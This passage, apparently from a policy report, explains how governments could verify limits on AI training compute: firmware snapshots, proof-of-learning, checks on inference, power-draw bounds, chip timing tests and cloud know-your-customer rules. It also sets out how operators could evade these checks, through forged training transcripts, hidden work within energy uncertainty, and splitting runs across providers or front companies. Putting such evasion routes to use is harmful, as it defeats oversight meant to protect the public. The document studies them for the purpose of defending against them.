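Inspections may also come too late. The formula gives a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end, by which time the operator could have copied the finished model. To stop a run, a verifier would have to use a lower threshold and sample chips continuously.

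These figures assume that C includes every chip the operator has and that every chip saves snapshots. Shavit acknowledges that many older chips lack the necessary security features. AI chips also run other work, such as climate models, and the firmware cannot easily detect whether it should be saving weights. Until someone solves this, Shavit would exempt some chips from monitoring, and the guarantee would not apply to them.

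### Inspecting chips and buildings

An inspector checks a chip's serial number to see whether it is the chip that the verifier selected and whether the operator still has it. The inspector also reads the stored hashes to see which weights the chip held, and looks for damage, which may show that someone has interfered with the firmware or the parts that protect it. Shavit assumes that a determined government with unlimited access to the chip could defeat those protections, but thinks that most attacks would leave physical marks.

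The inspector can visit the data centre, or the operator can remove the server's storage and send the rest of the server to a neutral site. Operators worried about espionage may prefer the neutral site. Visits are cheaper when the sample includes many chips in the same building.

Simpler inspections do not need new firmware. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that governments could begin these inspections immediately if they had access to data centres. Inspectors would count the chips and install security cameras to make sure that none were removed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add the IAEA practice of comparing a building with its plans, partly during construction, to check for hidden rooms. The operator's staff would accompany the inspectors throughout.

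These visits would confirm the total that the sampling formula depends on and give inspectors practice before the more difficult technology is ready, but they would reveal nothing about what the chips compute.

### Why a false transcript should be hard to make

The sampling calculation assumes that one snapshot is enough to expose a forbidden run. That is true only if the operator can't invent a permitted training history for the weights in the snapshot.

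This would probably be difficult. A shard contains millions or billions of numbers, and the starting weights, the settings, the data and the order of the data almost completely determine them. Ordinary training with a different history would be extremely unlikely to produce the same numbers, so a cheat would have to construct such a history deliberately. But nobody has proved that this is impossible, and researchers have already broken the early tests.

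Those tests come from proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 so that a developer could prove ownership of a model. As Shavit describes it, the developer saves a transcript during training. A verifier checks that the starting weights look random, picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeats the training between them. It accepts a pair if:

‖W − W′‖ < ε

W is the recorded second checkpoint, W′ is the one the verifier obtained, and ‖W − W′‖ is the distance between them. The tolerance ε allows for small numerical differences. Later researchers produced false transcripts that passed the original test.

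A government would face a harder problem than the one Jia and colleagues addressed. Someone who falsely claims to own a model has only its final weights and the unordered training data. An operator hiding a forbidden run also knows how the model was actually trained, and may be willing to use more compute on the forgery than on the run itself. Shavit says a protocol should nearly always accept true transcripts, require little work from the verifier, and make any successful forgery too expensive to attempt. Shavit leaves finding such a protocol to future work.

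Shavit does identify some advantages for the verifier. The operator has to submit its transcript before it knows which tests the verifier will use, and the verifier can keep some of them secret, as the IAEA does. The verifier could also require the operator to submit hashes of its settings and data before training starts. No snapshots would exist at that point, so the operator could not design a false history to fit them.

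Choi and colleagues developed these ideas further in 2023 as "proof-of-training-data". According to Baker and colleagues, Choi's team tested several requirements that a true transcript meets and that should be hard to meet with a false one. One is that randomness the verifier can check determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Another is that each checkpoint should show that the model has partly memorised the data it saw most recently. The team's experiments supported these defences but were limited in scope.

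Baker and colleagues say a declaration needs to be both faithful and unique. It is faithful if running the declared work really produces the claimed results, and unique if nobody could in practice have produced a faithful declaration without doing that work. Re-running parts of the work tests only whether the declaration is faithful. To establish that it is unique, the verifier needs further requirements like those of Choi and colleagues. Baker and colleagues list more than a dozen, including that the rest of the operator's compute is accounted for, which would leave the operator little compute for forging a declaration. They do not know which combination of requirements would be sufficient.

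Reinforcement learning weakens one of the most useful defences, because the operator can't commit at the start to data that the model has yet to generate. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the data were generated, but this means verifying a large amount of inference as part of the training run. They also worry about code that appears to train a model but does something else. An inspector, or an AI model acting as one, could check that the code is structured like normal training code, but no one has shown that this would catch a skilled programmer.

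### Numerical differences and the cost of repetition

Two honest runs of the same training code may produce different weights. Chips round the result of each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A chip splits long sums among many parallel units, which may not finish in the same order each time. During training, each step starts from the result of the previous one, so small differences build up.

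Hashes cannot compare such results, because the slightest difference changes the whole hash. The verifier instead checks that the operator's original shard matches its hash exactly, then that the repeated run comes within ε of that shard. If ε is too small, the verifier will accuse honest operators, and if it is too large, a forged shard could pass. Repeating short segments helps because each one starts from a recorded checkpoint.

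Repeating an entire run would take as much computation as the run itself. If a verifier divides a transcript into 1,000 segments and 50 are false, repeating about 45 random segments, or 4.5% of the run, gives a 90% chance of including a false one. If only ten are false, the verifier has to repeat about 205 for the same chance. Random repetition is poor at finding a forgery with few false segments, and Baker and colleagues recommend tests that need little computation and that the verifier can apply to every segment. Shavit thinks that operators would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%.

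The best measurements come from AFTUNE, a system that Jin, Zhang and colleagues built for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model they are not allowed to see (*Trusting What You Cannot See*, 2026). The company saves hashes at regular intervals between training steps and between groups of layers, which divides the computation into blocks. The customer later selects some of these blocks, and each one is repeated in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner should not be able to alter.

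Recording the hashes slowed fine-tuning by 11–36% for two language models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Checking one block took between 21 seconds and about two minutes. If 100 of 1,000 blocks were altered, checking ten blocks would give a 65% chance of catching the company, and checking 30 would give a chance of about 96%.

Storage was the larger burden. For the 14-billion-parameter model, AFTUNE saved at least 179 GB per 2,048 training examples, so a million examples would fill about 87 terabytes. A verifier of frontier training runs would have to save much less per example and therefore re-run longer segments, which takes more computation and lets the results diverge further from the original run.

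AFTUNE shows that a company can record its training as it happens and let someone else check parts of it afterwards. But the customer in these tests supplied the data and settings, and so knew what the run should have been. A government verifier would have to rely on the operator's account of both. Jin and colleagues also exclude attacks on the protected area of the processor, which would be a serious omission if the operator were a state.

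### Protecting the operator's secrets

The transcript of a frontier training run contains almost everything a competitor would want to steal. Shavit therefore proposes checking it on a trusted cluster, a small set of chips with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The operator loads the transcript onto the cluster, which checks whether the transcript matches the hashes submitted earlier, runs the verifier's tests and reports only whether the transcript passed.

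The verifier needs to know that the cluster's results are genuine, and the operator needs to know that the cluster won't leak its secrets. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier supply and secure the machines while the operator controls the surrounding room. The operator would search people for storage devices, block radio signals and limit how much data leaves. A pass-or-fail report contains a single bit, but an explanation of a failure could be long enough to reveal part of an algorithm.

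To repeat training accurately, the cluster should use the same type of chip as the operator, so Shavit suggests building one cluster for each type. That would be awkward in an agreement between rival countries, since each would have to trust chips designed by the other. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order". The operator could convert its code to run on the verifier's chips, but the results would be less similar to those of the original run. Imitating an unfamiliar chip in software would avoid that problem but would be about 10,000 times slower, according to an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed.

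A zero-knowledge proof, which proves cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could in principle remove the need for a trusted cluster. In 2023, Shavit judged such proofs too inefficient for large training runs. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a protocol for language models in which the developer commits to a checkpoint and then proves how it performs on a test the auditor chooses. This suits rules about a model's abilities, but a limit on FLOP would also require proof of how much training led to the checkpoint.

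### Checking declared inference

Under a rule that forbids large training runs but permits inference, an operator may declare most of its chips' time as inference. If no one checks that declaration, the operator could also label hidden training as inference. Checking the amount of inference is as important as checking the type of work, because an operator that declared twice as much inference as it performed would have half of that chip time free for something else.

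Shavit's snapshots could help, since weights do not change during inference. A chip that served the same shard of the same model all month should produce the same hash in every snapshot. Matching hashes would confirm which model was in memory, but not how many requests the chip answered.

Counting the requests requires records of them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a system in which a company logs every input and output, along with the model version, code and random seed. An isolated server then re-runs a random sample of the requests using trusted copies of the model and code. The system is designed to stop thieves from smuggling out a model's weights by hiding them in its answers, but a verifier could also use it to check declared work.

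Such records contain users' private messages. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator send the verifier a hash of each request. The verifier would then choose which requests the operator keeps for later checks, without seeing any of them. The operator could store these for only a few days and delete the rest. They estimate that storing all the data would add around 0.01% to the cost of inference, so the main obstacle is privacy.

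Inference is easier to repeat exactly than training, and software for doing so improved quickly in 2026. A server normally processes several users' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which numbers are added, and therefore the result. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that two popular serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted calculations whose results do not depend on the group. It proposes a more flexible method, in which the server generates text as usual, repeats the work in a fixed order, and goes back if the two disagree. *Vosti* (2026) uses machine-checked proofs to show that grouping, scheduling and stored earlier results cannot change even one bit of its output if the model and server configuration stay the same.

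If a run can be repeated exactly, the verifier no longer needs to tolerate small differences in the results. *EigenAI* (2026) relies on this to settle disputes, since any difference between two runs shows that one of them was wrong. Without exact repetition, the size of the differences depends heavily on the number format. Jin and colleagues found that inference in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, produced differences large enough to hide deliberate tampering. In a 32-bit format, the differences were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller.

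Small deviations can still escape a statistical check. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) presents a test that the verifier can update after every response while keeping the total risk of a false alarm below a chosen level, however long it watches. In experiments on four models, the test quickly detected senders who did not know the random seed. After 250 responses, it had still missed some who knew the seed and hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token (a word or part of a word). Leaks that slow might be impractical for stealing a whole model, but they could still reveal a password. They matter less to a verifier checking whether large amounts of chip time went to inference.

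### Proofs of inference without access to the model

Repeating inference to check it requires a copy of the model. Cryptographic proofs avoid this, but producing them has taken a great deal of computation. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, cite a time of about 15 minutes for one proof from a 13-billion-parameter model. In their own method, which takes milliseconds, the operator commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation, and the verifier checks a few random paths from the output back to the input. In tests on an image classifier and a 7-billion-parameter language model, the method reliably detected answers from a substantially different model.

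The method uses fewer resources but gives weaker assurance. It checks only part of each calculation, although repeated queries make cheating harder to hide. It also reveals some of the model's internal values, so it is not a zero-knowledge proof.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) keeps those values secret and lets the operator use its normal serving software, while a separate program prepares the proof afterwards. For a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, one proof took 450 seconds on a graphics processor. Checking one type of proof takes about 10 milliseconds. Proving every answer would take an operator too long, but it could prove a sample that the verifier selected.

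Song designed the system to protect customers from companies that secretly substitute a cheaper model, so its default settings tolerate errors in just under half of the computation. A verifier who used those settings to account for chip time might credit an operator with nearly twice the work it had done. Reducing the tolerance to 10% would require about 6.6 times the resources for each proof.

The proof also shows only that the operator has a valid record of the calculation, not which chip performed it. An operator could therefore declare that one cluster answered the requests when another did. This would not matter to a customer, but a verifier needs to know what each monitored cluster was doing.

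### Which parts exist

| Part | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Possible now, given access |
| Firmware that saves and hashes weights | Design |
| Recording and partly repeating training | Research system, tested on fine-tuning |
| Tests that expose false transcripts | Limited experiments |
| Cluster that both sides trust | Design |
| Exactly repeatable inference | Available in popular serving software |
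| Statistical checks on repeated inference | Tested on four models |
| Cryptographic proofs of inference | Prototypes |

The parts that already work mostly serve customers or companies that want to check their own systems, where the parties agree on what the computer should be doing. An agreement between rivals would most need the parts that are still only designs. Ansari rates both proof-of-learning and Shavit's scheme as needing further research and development. Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and want outside experts to attack the tests before any government relies on them.

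Another design would avoid relying on firmware on the operator's chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would hash and time-stamp all data entering or leaving a cluster. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounted for the recorded traffic. Adding the gateway to existing data centres would be easier than adding new firmware to existing chips, but so far the gateway is only a schematic.

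Companies could start before any of this is finished. Shavit suggests that they publish hashes of the transcripts of their large runs and help one another check them, which would give researchers realistic material for testing. The hashes would cover only the runs a company chose to disclose, so they could not show that it had trained nothing else.

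## How much undeclared computation can be ruled out

Checks on declared training runs cannot show that the operator trained nothing else on the same chips. Baker and colleagues therefore separate checking declared uses from ruling out undeclared ones, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. For known data centres, the main proposal is compute accounting.

### Adding up the verified work

In compute accounting, the verifier subtracts the work it has confirmed from the most work the operator's chips could have done. If the remainder is too small for a prohibited run, the verifier can rule one out without learning what the chips did with the rest of their time.

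Suppose an operator has 10,000 H100s, and the verifier confirms declared work that accounts for 95% of their capacity over 90 days. At peak speed, the chips could have performed:

10,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds = 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The other 5% is about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly four times the strictest proposed limit of 10^24. Even at 40% of peak speed, it would be enough for a run of 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The operator may be innocent, since repairs and gaps between jobs could easily take up 5% of the time. But the verifier would have to account for 98.7% of capacity to rule out a breach.

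The share needed over 90 days depends on the number of chips and on the limit:

| H100s | Limit of 10^24 FLOP | Limit of 10^25 FLOP | Limit of 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 87% | None | None |
| 10,000 | 98.7% | 87% | None |
| 100,000 | 99.87% | 98.7% | None |

"None" means that the chips could not reach the limit in 90 days even at full speed. But a run can pause and resume, so the verifier would have to add each period's unaccounted-for capacity to the next period's. Over a full year, the operator with 10,000 chips would have to account for 99.7% of capacity under a 10^24 limit.

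### Converting work into chip time

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that a cloud company could use to report each customer's compute:

compute = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

A verifier can use electricity meters to measure how long the chips are active, but establishing their utilisation (the share of peak speed they reach) is much harder. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the code.

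The simplest proposed solution is to count chip-hours and assume that the declared work ran efficiently. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 694,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation and 556,000 at 50%. If the verifier assumes 50% and an honest operator reached only 40%, the operator has 139,000 chip-hours that it cannot explain. If the verifier assumes 40% and the operator reached 50%, the verifier credits the run with 139,000 chip-hours it never used, enough for another 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP of undeclared computation at the same utilisation.

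Baker and colleagues would assume a high efficiency, which makes cheating harder but causes more false alarms. The verifier could help honest operators reach that efficiency, but would have to share technology with them.

The verifier could instead estimate the number of operations from the chips' power draw and compare it with the number the declared work required. Honest operators may have a gap to explain here too, because training programs often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a declared run of 10^25 FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The difference is five times a limit of 10^24 FLOP. An agreement could cap repeated calculation, but this would make training less efficient. Inference normally has no such repetition, so estimating operations from power draw suits it better.

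Baker and colleagues also suggest counting only chip-hours when power readings match the pattern expected from a confirmed job. They want researchers to test whether an operator could finish a job in fewer chip-hours while producing the same pattern.

All of these methods give operators a reason to overstate their declared work, because they can use the excess to hide other computation. Baker and colleagues propose searching declarations for duplicates, checking code for useless calculations, and requiring operators to reproduce intermediate results. They expect useless calculations to be the hardest problem. A partial re-run can confirm that a program produces the declared output without showing that the chips performed every operation in it.

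Records made inside the chip would avoid much of this estimation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors it. This processor would issue a signed receipt for each intermediate result, stating how many operations went into it. Other processors would add up these counts and could confirm that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations without revealing the exact total. An operator could then show that its receipts, including those for idle or offline chips, account for the full capacity of its data centres.

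Nobody has built such a system, and Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to compromise on security. They also list as an open problem how to stop developers from bringing in uncounted compute through training data, for example by training on the outputs of a larger model.

Whichever method the verifier uses, the capacity figure has to include every chip in the building. Parshall suggests comparing the electricity a declared site draws from the grid with the readings of meters inside it. A gap between the two could mean that the site is powering hidden machines.

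### Why power does not reveal the number of operations

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, revised in November 2026, Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work a perfect power meter could rule out on chips the verifier already knows about. The meter measures the total energy used. To convert this into a number of operations, the verifier needs to know how much energy each operation took.

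A chip uses energy whenever its transistors switch. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers switches far more of them than multiplying two 8-bit numbers. The values matter too, because a long series of zeros causes very little switching. Fetching data from more distant memory takes extra energy, and the energy used by each operation rises with the square of the supply voltage, which the chip adjusts along with its clock speed. The operator controls all of these factors, and a power meter cannot separate their effects.

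Kimpson and colleagues measured the effects on an Nvidia A100, the predecessor of the H100. Changing the number format altered the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, and changing the values altered it by a factor of 1.9. The location of the data changed it by only 4%, although location would probably matter more in work that depends on memory speed. They could not vary the voltage, so they assumed a factor of 1.5 from published data.

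Across the combinations tested, the energy used per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Without any information about the work, the number of operations performed with a given amount of computing energy could therefore vary by a factor of about 25.

### Two caps on hidden work

Kimpson and colleagues express this uncertainty as a ratio, β. It is the largest amount of hidden work that the meter cannot rule out, divided by the amount the chip could do at peak speed in the number format of the declared work. If β is 0, no hidden work is possible. If β is 1, hidden work could equal the chip's peak output in that format. β can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format.

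The calculation assumes the verifier has already confirmed that the chip did the declared work in the declared format. Energy and machine time still limit what else the chip could have done.

The verifier has to accept any energy reading that honest work could explain, so it must allow for the declared work at its most expensive. If that work actually cost less, the difference could have powered hidden operations. The same applies to overhead, the power a chip draws whether or not it is computing. The energy cap is:

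hidden share ≤ s × h + b

- h is the declared work as a share of the chip's peak capacity
- s is the uncertainty in the energy cost of a declared operation, divided by the lowest cost of a hidden one
- b is the number of hidden operations that the uncertain part of the overhead could power, as a share of peak capacity.

On the A100, declared 16-bit operations each use between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, and hidden 8-bit operations each use at least 0.51, so s is (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51, or about 2.14. The overhead was uncertain by 41.2 watts, enough to power 8.1 × 10^13 hidden operations a second. The chip's 16-bit peak is 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second, so b is about 0.26.

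Hidden work also needs time on the chip. Even at peak speed, the declared work takes up a share h of the period, which leaves at most 1 − h. The time cap is:

hidden share ≤ g × (1 − h)

Here g is the peak speed of the hidden format divided by that of the declared one. An A100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so g is 2 when the hidden work is 8-bit and the declared work is 16-bit.

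Hidden work has to stay within both caps. As h increases, the declared work provides more cover in the energy reading but leaves less time. The worst case for the verifier is where the two caps are equal, at h = (g − b) / (s + g), or 0.42. Substituting this into either cap gives:

β = g(s + b) / (s + g) = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) = 1.16

In an hour at this level, the uncertainty is about 514 kilojoules for the declared work and 148 kilojoules for the overhead. That much energy could power 1.3 × 10^18 hidden operations, which is also the most the chip could complete in the remaining 58% of the hour. The energy reading therefore rules out no more hidden computation than the time cap already does.

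A training run that reaches 40% of peak speed has an h of 0.4, so ordinary training is very close to the worst case. The meter is more useful when an operator declares its chips idle. With h at zero, the energy cap limits hidden work to 0.26, while the time cap alone would allow 2.

The figure of 1.16 is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that declared work, overhead and hidden work can all use the least possible energy at once, and that the chip reaches its published peak speeds. With the speeds Kimpson and colleagues measured, β would be 0.91. They also ran a schedule on a real A100 that passed the energy test while hiding 0.41 of the chip's capacity, so the true worst case lies between 0.41 and 1.16. If a whole data centre behaved the same way, the 10,000 chips in the earlier example could hide at least 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, more than thirty times a 10^24 limit.

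### What would tighten the bound

Kimpson and colleagues then calculated how far β would fall if the verifier knew more or could assume more about the operator. Each row below keeps the conditions of the rows above it. The last column applies the A100 results to the 10,000 H100s over 90 days, as a rough illustration.

| Added condition | β | Hidden operations not excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier confirms the declared number format | 1.16 | 9.0 × 10^25 |
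| Verifier re-runs declared work at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| Hidden work is one of two tested AI calculations | 0.071 | 5.5 × 10^24 |
| Overhead is that of a chip already in use | 0.059 | 4.6 × 10^24 |

Re-running the declared work produced the largest absolute reduction, because it lets the verifier measure what the work requires instead of allowing for the full range. Re-running helps only if the verifier also knows the clock speed of the operator's chips, and with it the voltage. Otherwise β stays at about 1. Chips could report their clock speed in signed messages, operators could lock it, or an antenna near the rack might detect it from radio emissions. None of these methods is ready for use.

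The figure of 0.34 also assumes that the verifier's chips use almost the same energy per operation as the operator's. Four A100s differed by no more than 2–3%, but a larger difference between manufacturers could raise β to about 0.54.

Restricting the type of hidden work considered produced the largest proportional reduction in β, almost fivefold. The figure of 0.51 picojoules per operation came from multiplying zeros, which achieves nothing useful. When Kimpson and colleagues measured part of a real language model processing text, each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules. This reduction depends on an assumption about what the operator is hiding, and other useful calculations might use less energy.

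A milder assumption is that a hidden training run would use 16-bit numbers. Kimpson and colleagues consider this likely because they do not think anyone could train a frontier model in 8-bit integers. This assumption alone lowers β from 1.16 to 0.66. Combining it with re-running at a known clock speed lowers β to 0.23.

The final restriction changed little, but about 70% of the remaining uncertainty comes from overhead. If the verifier could measure overhead directly, β would fall to 0.030. About 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP could still go undetected on the 10,000 chips, so in this example the verifier could enforce a limit of 10^25 FLOP but not one of 10^24.

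Real data centres would be harder to check than the single chips Kimpson and colleagues tested. They read energy use from the chips' own counters, but an external meter would also record losses in power conversion and cooling. An operator could also distribute declared work unevenly across thousands of chips. Kimpson and colleagues have not yet extended the bound to a whole facility.

### Testing whether a chip has resources to spare

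A verifier could also give a chip tasks and time how long it takes to answer, because other work on the chip would slow its answers. Saleh K. Monfared and colleagues developed four such tests that do not rely on trusted hardware.

The most promising method is a memory challenge. The verifier fills a large part of the chip's memory with random data, which the operator cannot compress. After a random wait of up to two minutes, the verifier sends a new random number. The chip must combine this number with the stored data in a calculation that reads from unpredictable locations in memory, and return a hash of the result. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the chip has to fetch the data over a slower connection, so it answers late.

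Monfared and colleagues stored 60 GB of data in an H100's memory. Moving the data to the server's main memory delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds, which made it easy to tell where the data was stored. The delay also appeared when they loaded a model with 72 billion parameters, because the model pushed some of the data out of the chip's memory.

The other tests occupy the chip's arithmetic units. One makes the chip search for a number whose hash falls below a target, and another uses large matrix multiplications, which account for most of the arithmetic in AI work. A third requires a long series of calculations that extra processors cannot speed up. In trials on an H100 and an older Nvidia T4, running a language model at the same time slowed the answers, and larger models generally slowed them more.

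Search puzzles give a noisy measurement because the time to find a solution depends on luck. The times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the average of 400 solutions still has a standard error of 5%. A verifier would need many more solutions to reliably detect a hidden job that slowed the puzzles by 5%, and the chip would use power while finding them.

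In ten-minute trials, the continuous puzzles noticeably slowed language models running on the same chip and increased its power use. The memory challenge barely affected speed or power use, but it occupied three quarters of an H100's 80 GB of memory, which an operator could not spare if the chip needed the space for a large model. The method is therefore better suited to checking that a chip is idle than to finding hidden work beside a legitimate job.

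All four tests depend on the selected chip doing the work itself. Monfared and colleagues can identify a chip's model from small rounding differences, but not the individual chip, and they accept answers from another chip of the same model. A verifier accounting for compute could not accept such substitutes, because an idle chip might answer for a busy one. Preventing this would require each answer to be signed with a key inside the chip, so the verifier would still have to trust the hardware. Monfared and colleagues report no rates of false alarms or missed violations, and leave formal thresholds to future work.

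For declared idle time, a simpler solution is to switch the chips off. A meter on their power supply can then confirm that they are drawing no power and so cannot be doing hidden work. If the chips were really idle, the operator loses little except the ability to use them again at short notice.

### Recognising training and measuring its quantity

Classifiers can recognise training from power readings with high accuracy, but the same kind of signal gives only weak limits on how much computation is undeclared. The two methods use different parts of the signal. Kimpson and colleagues' bound uses only the total energy over a period, while the classifiers use patterns in the signal during that period, and some ignore the signal's size. Kimpson's monitor, for example, uses 25 statistics, none of which depends on the size of the current.

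A classifier could therefore be right every time without giving a figure in FLOP. If an operator secretly trained a second model on the chips from a declared training run, the classifier would correctly label both as training, and the verifier would have no reason to object. The facility meter that Kimpson and colleagues simulated has the same limitation.

Whether a verifier needs to know the amount of computation depends on the rule. If a data centre may run only inference, any confirmed training is a breach, whatever the amount. A verifier could enforce that rule with a classifier, if the classifier were reliable enough at detecting disguised training. Under a cap on total FLOP, an operator may train some models but not others, so the verifier also needs compute accounting.

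The two kinds of evidence might be more powerful together, because a hidden training run would have to fit within the unexplained energy and also avoid producing a recognisable pattern. Kimpson and colleagues expect that a verifier could learn more from changes in power over time than from total energy use, especially if the operator had committed to a schedule in advance. Nobody has yet calculated how much combining the evidence would lower β.

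## Enforcement by cloud providers and data-centre operators

Cloud companies already roughly track how much compute each customer uses, because they charge by the chip-hour. They also know who signed the contract and can cut off access. A government could therefore enforce some limits through billing systems and contracts long before anyone installs probes or new firmware. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares the role it proposes for these companies to that of airlines, which have to keep passenger records, check identities and sometimes refuse boarding.

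Renting out chips also gives a government more control than selling them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) points out that nobody can recall an exported chip or control its use, but a provider can see how much compute each customer uses and stop supplying it at any time.

### A know-your-customer scheme step by step

Banks have to identify their customers, monitor their accounts and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim propose similar duties for companies that provide large amounts of compute.

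The government would first set a threshold in total FLOP. Egan and Heim suggested the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were leading models in 2023. Only a handful of customers would have exceeded it, and they could have afforded the paperwork, since training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million.

The provider would keep a running total of each customer's operations, calculated from chip-hours. At 40% of peak speed, a customer would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 6.9 million H100-hours. Many customers state in their contract how much compute they will need. Others buy more as they go, so the provider would have to start the full identity check before they reached the threshold.

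For that check, the customer would supply proof of incorporation, a list of directors, and the name, nationality and identity number of each beneficial owner. A beneficial owner is anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or owns at least 25% of it. The provider would compare these details with government registers, and ask what the compute was for and whether the customer would sublet any of it.

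The provider would report any customer that matched a high-risk profile set by the government. Warning signs could include an entry on a sanctions list, funding from an unclear source, or a request for far more compute than the leading models needed. If the rules barred the customer, the provider would refuse or suspend access. It would record each decision for later investigations. The provider could enforce a training limit in the same way, by withholding chips until the customer showed that a regulator had approved the run.

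Providers would keep checking after approval, because a customer might declare inference and then train a model. Egan and Heim suggest looking at the type of cluster, the connections between its chips and the hours used, which the provider knows from the order. A provider could also use a telemetry classifier, with the error rates described earlier. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably estimate the type and amount of work from information they mostly already have. But a provider would need access to a customer's code and data to find out what data the customer trained on or whether it ran a required safety test.

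The history of banking suggests that such duties must be backed by penalties. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, although customers also became more evasive. Cloud providers have a similar incentive to ignore violations. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a provider that refuses a 10^25 FLOP run loses about $14 million in revenue.

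### One run split among four providers

Egan and Heim expect AI developers to try to avoid compute reporting thresholds by splitting up their usage, as some bank customers have done with cash. US banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers began to split large sums among several accounts or days. Congress eventually made this practice, known as structuring, a crime.

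Suppose a developer wants to complete a 10^25 FLOP run in 90 days and divides it equally among four providers. Each provider reports customers who reach 10^25 FLOP.

| | Each provider's records | All four combined |
|---|---|---|
| H100s rented | 800 | 3,200 |
| H100-hours | 1.7 million | 6.9 million |
| FLOP at 40% of peak speed | 2.5 × 10^24 | 10^25 |
| FLOP at full speed | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^25 |

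Each provider sees a customer whose computing use is a quarter of the threshold. Even a cautious provider that assumed the chips ran at full speed would estimate less than two thirds of the threshold. Unless providers shared records, the government would have to cut the threshold to a quarter of its current level to catch this customer, and a developer could respond by using eight providers.

Combining providers' records would immediately reveal a developer's total computing use if it used its own name everywhere. If it used four front companies, someone would have to match them by beneficial owner, which would depend on accurate ownership information. Egan and Heim pointed to a US rule that would require companies registered in the country to report their owners from January 2024, but the Treasury exempted domestic companies in March 2025. Investigators might still notice that four new companies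 paid from the same bank account or ordered similar clusters in the same week.

The combined records would also have to cover a long period, because the developer could train with one provider for three weeks, save the weights and continue with the next, instead of renting from all four at once. A register of current customers only would not show this.

The verifier could use the register to find customers with high totals and ask them for a declaration. Each provider could then check the part that covers its own cloud. A high total would not prove a breach, because a company may spread its inference over four clouds in case one fails.

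Sharing becomes more important as the limit falls. Under a 10^24 FLOP limit, the developer in the example would need only about 80 H100s from each provider. Orders of that size are common, so providers would overwhelm a small regulator if they reported every customer who placed one.

Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict the exchange of customer information between competitors, and ask the government to publish guidance on what the law allows. Providers could instead tell a government office how much compute each customer buys. The office would add up the figures across providers without showing any provider its rivals' customers. It would then hold a valuable list, which it would have to protect from spies and leaks.

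### The duties in US law before November 2026

Executive Order 14110 would have introduced part of this scheme. According to Heim and colleagues, the order directed the government to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. These duties did not cover American customers, and Heim and colleagues recommended extending record-keeping to those who used as much compute as frontier training requires.

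The Commerce Department proposed a customer-identification rule in January 2024, but had not finalised it a year later, when the new administration revoked the order that had linked checks on foreign customers to AI training. The proposal also rested on a January 2021 order that remained in force, so the checks still had some legal basis.

Customer checks returned through export controls in January 2026, when the department began to consider licences for some chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to go to China. It had previously presumed that it would refuse them. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists customer checks and safeguards on remote access among the conditions. According to *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, exporters must also give the department a list of intended remote users who are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent is there. With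 lists from every exporter, officials could notice a company that planned to rent from several data centres, but they would still need usage records to know how much each user computed.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A broader duty took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the duty is meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. "Super Intelligence" in the title means AI, which a recent executive order renamed.

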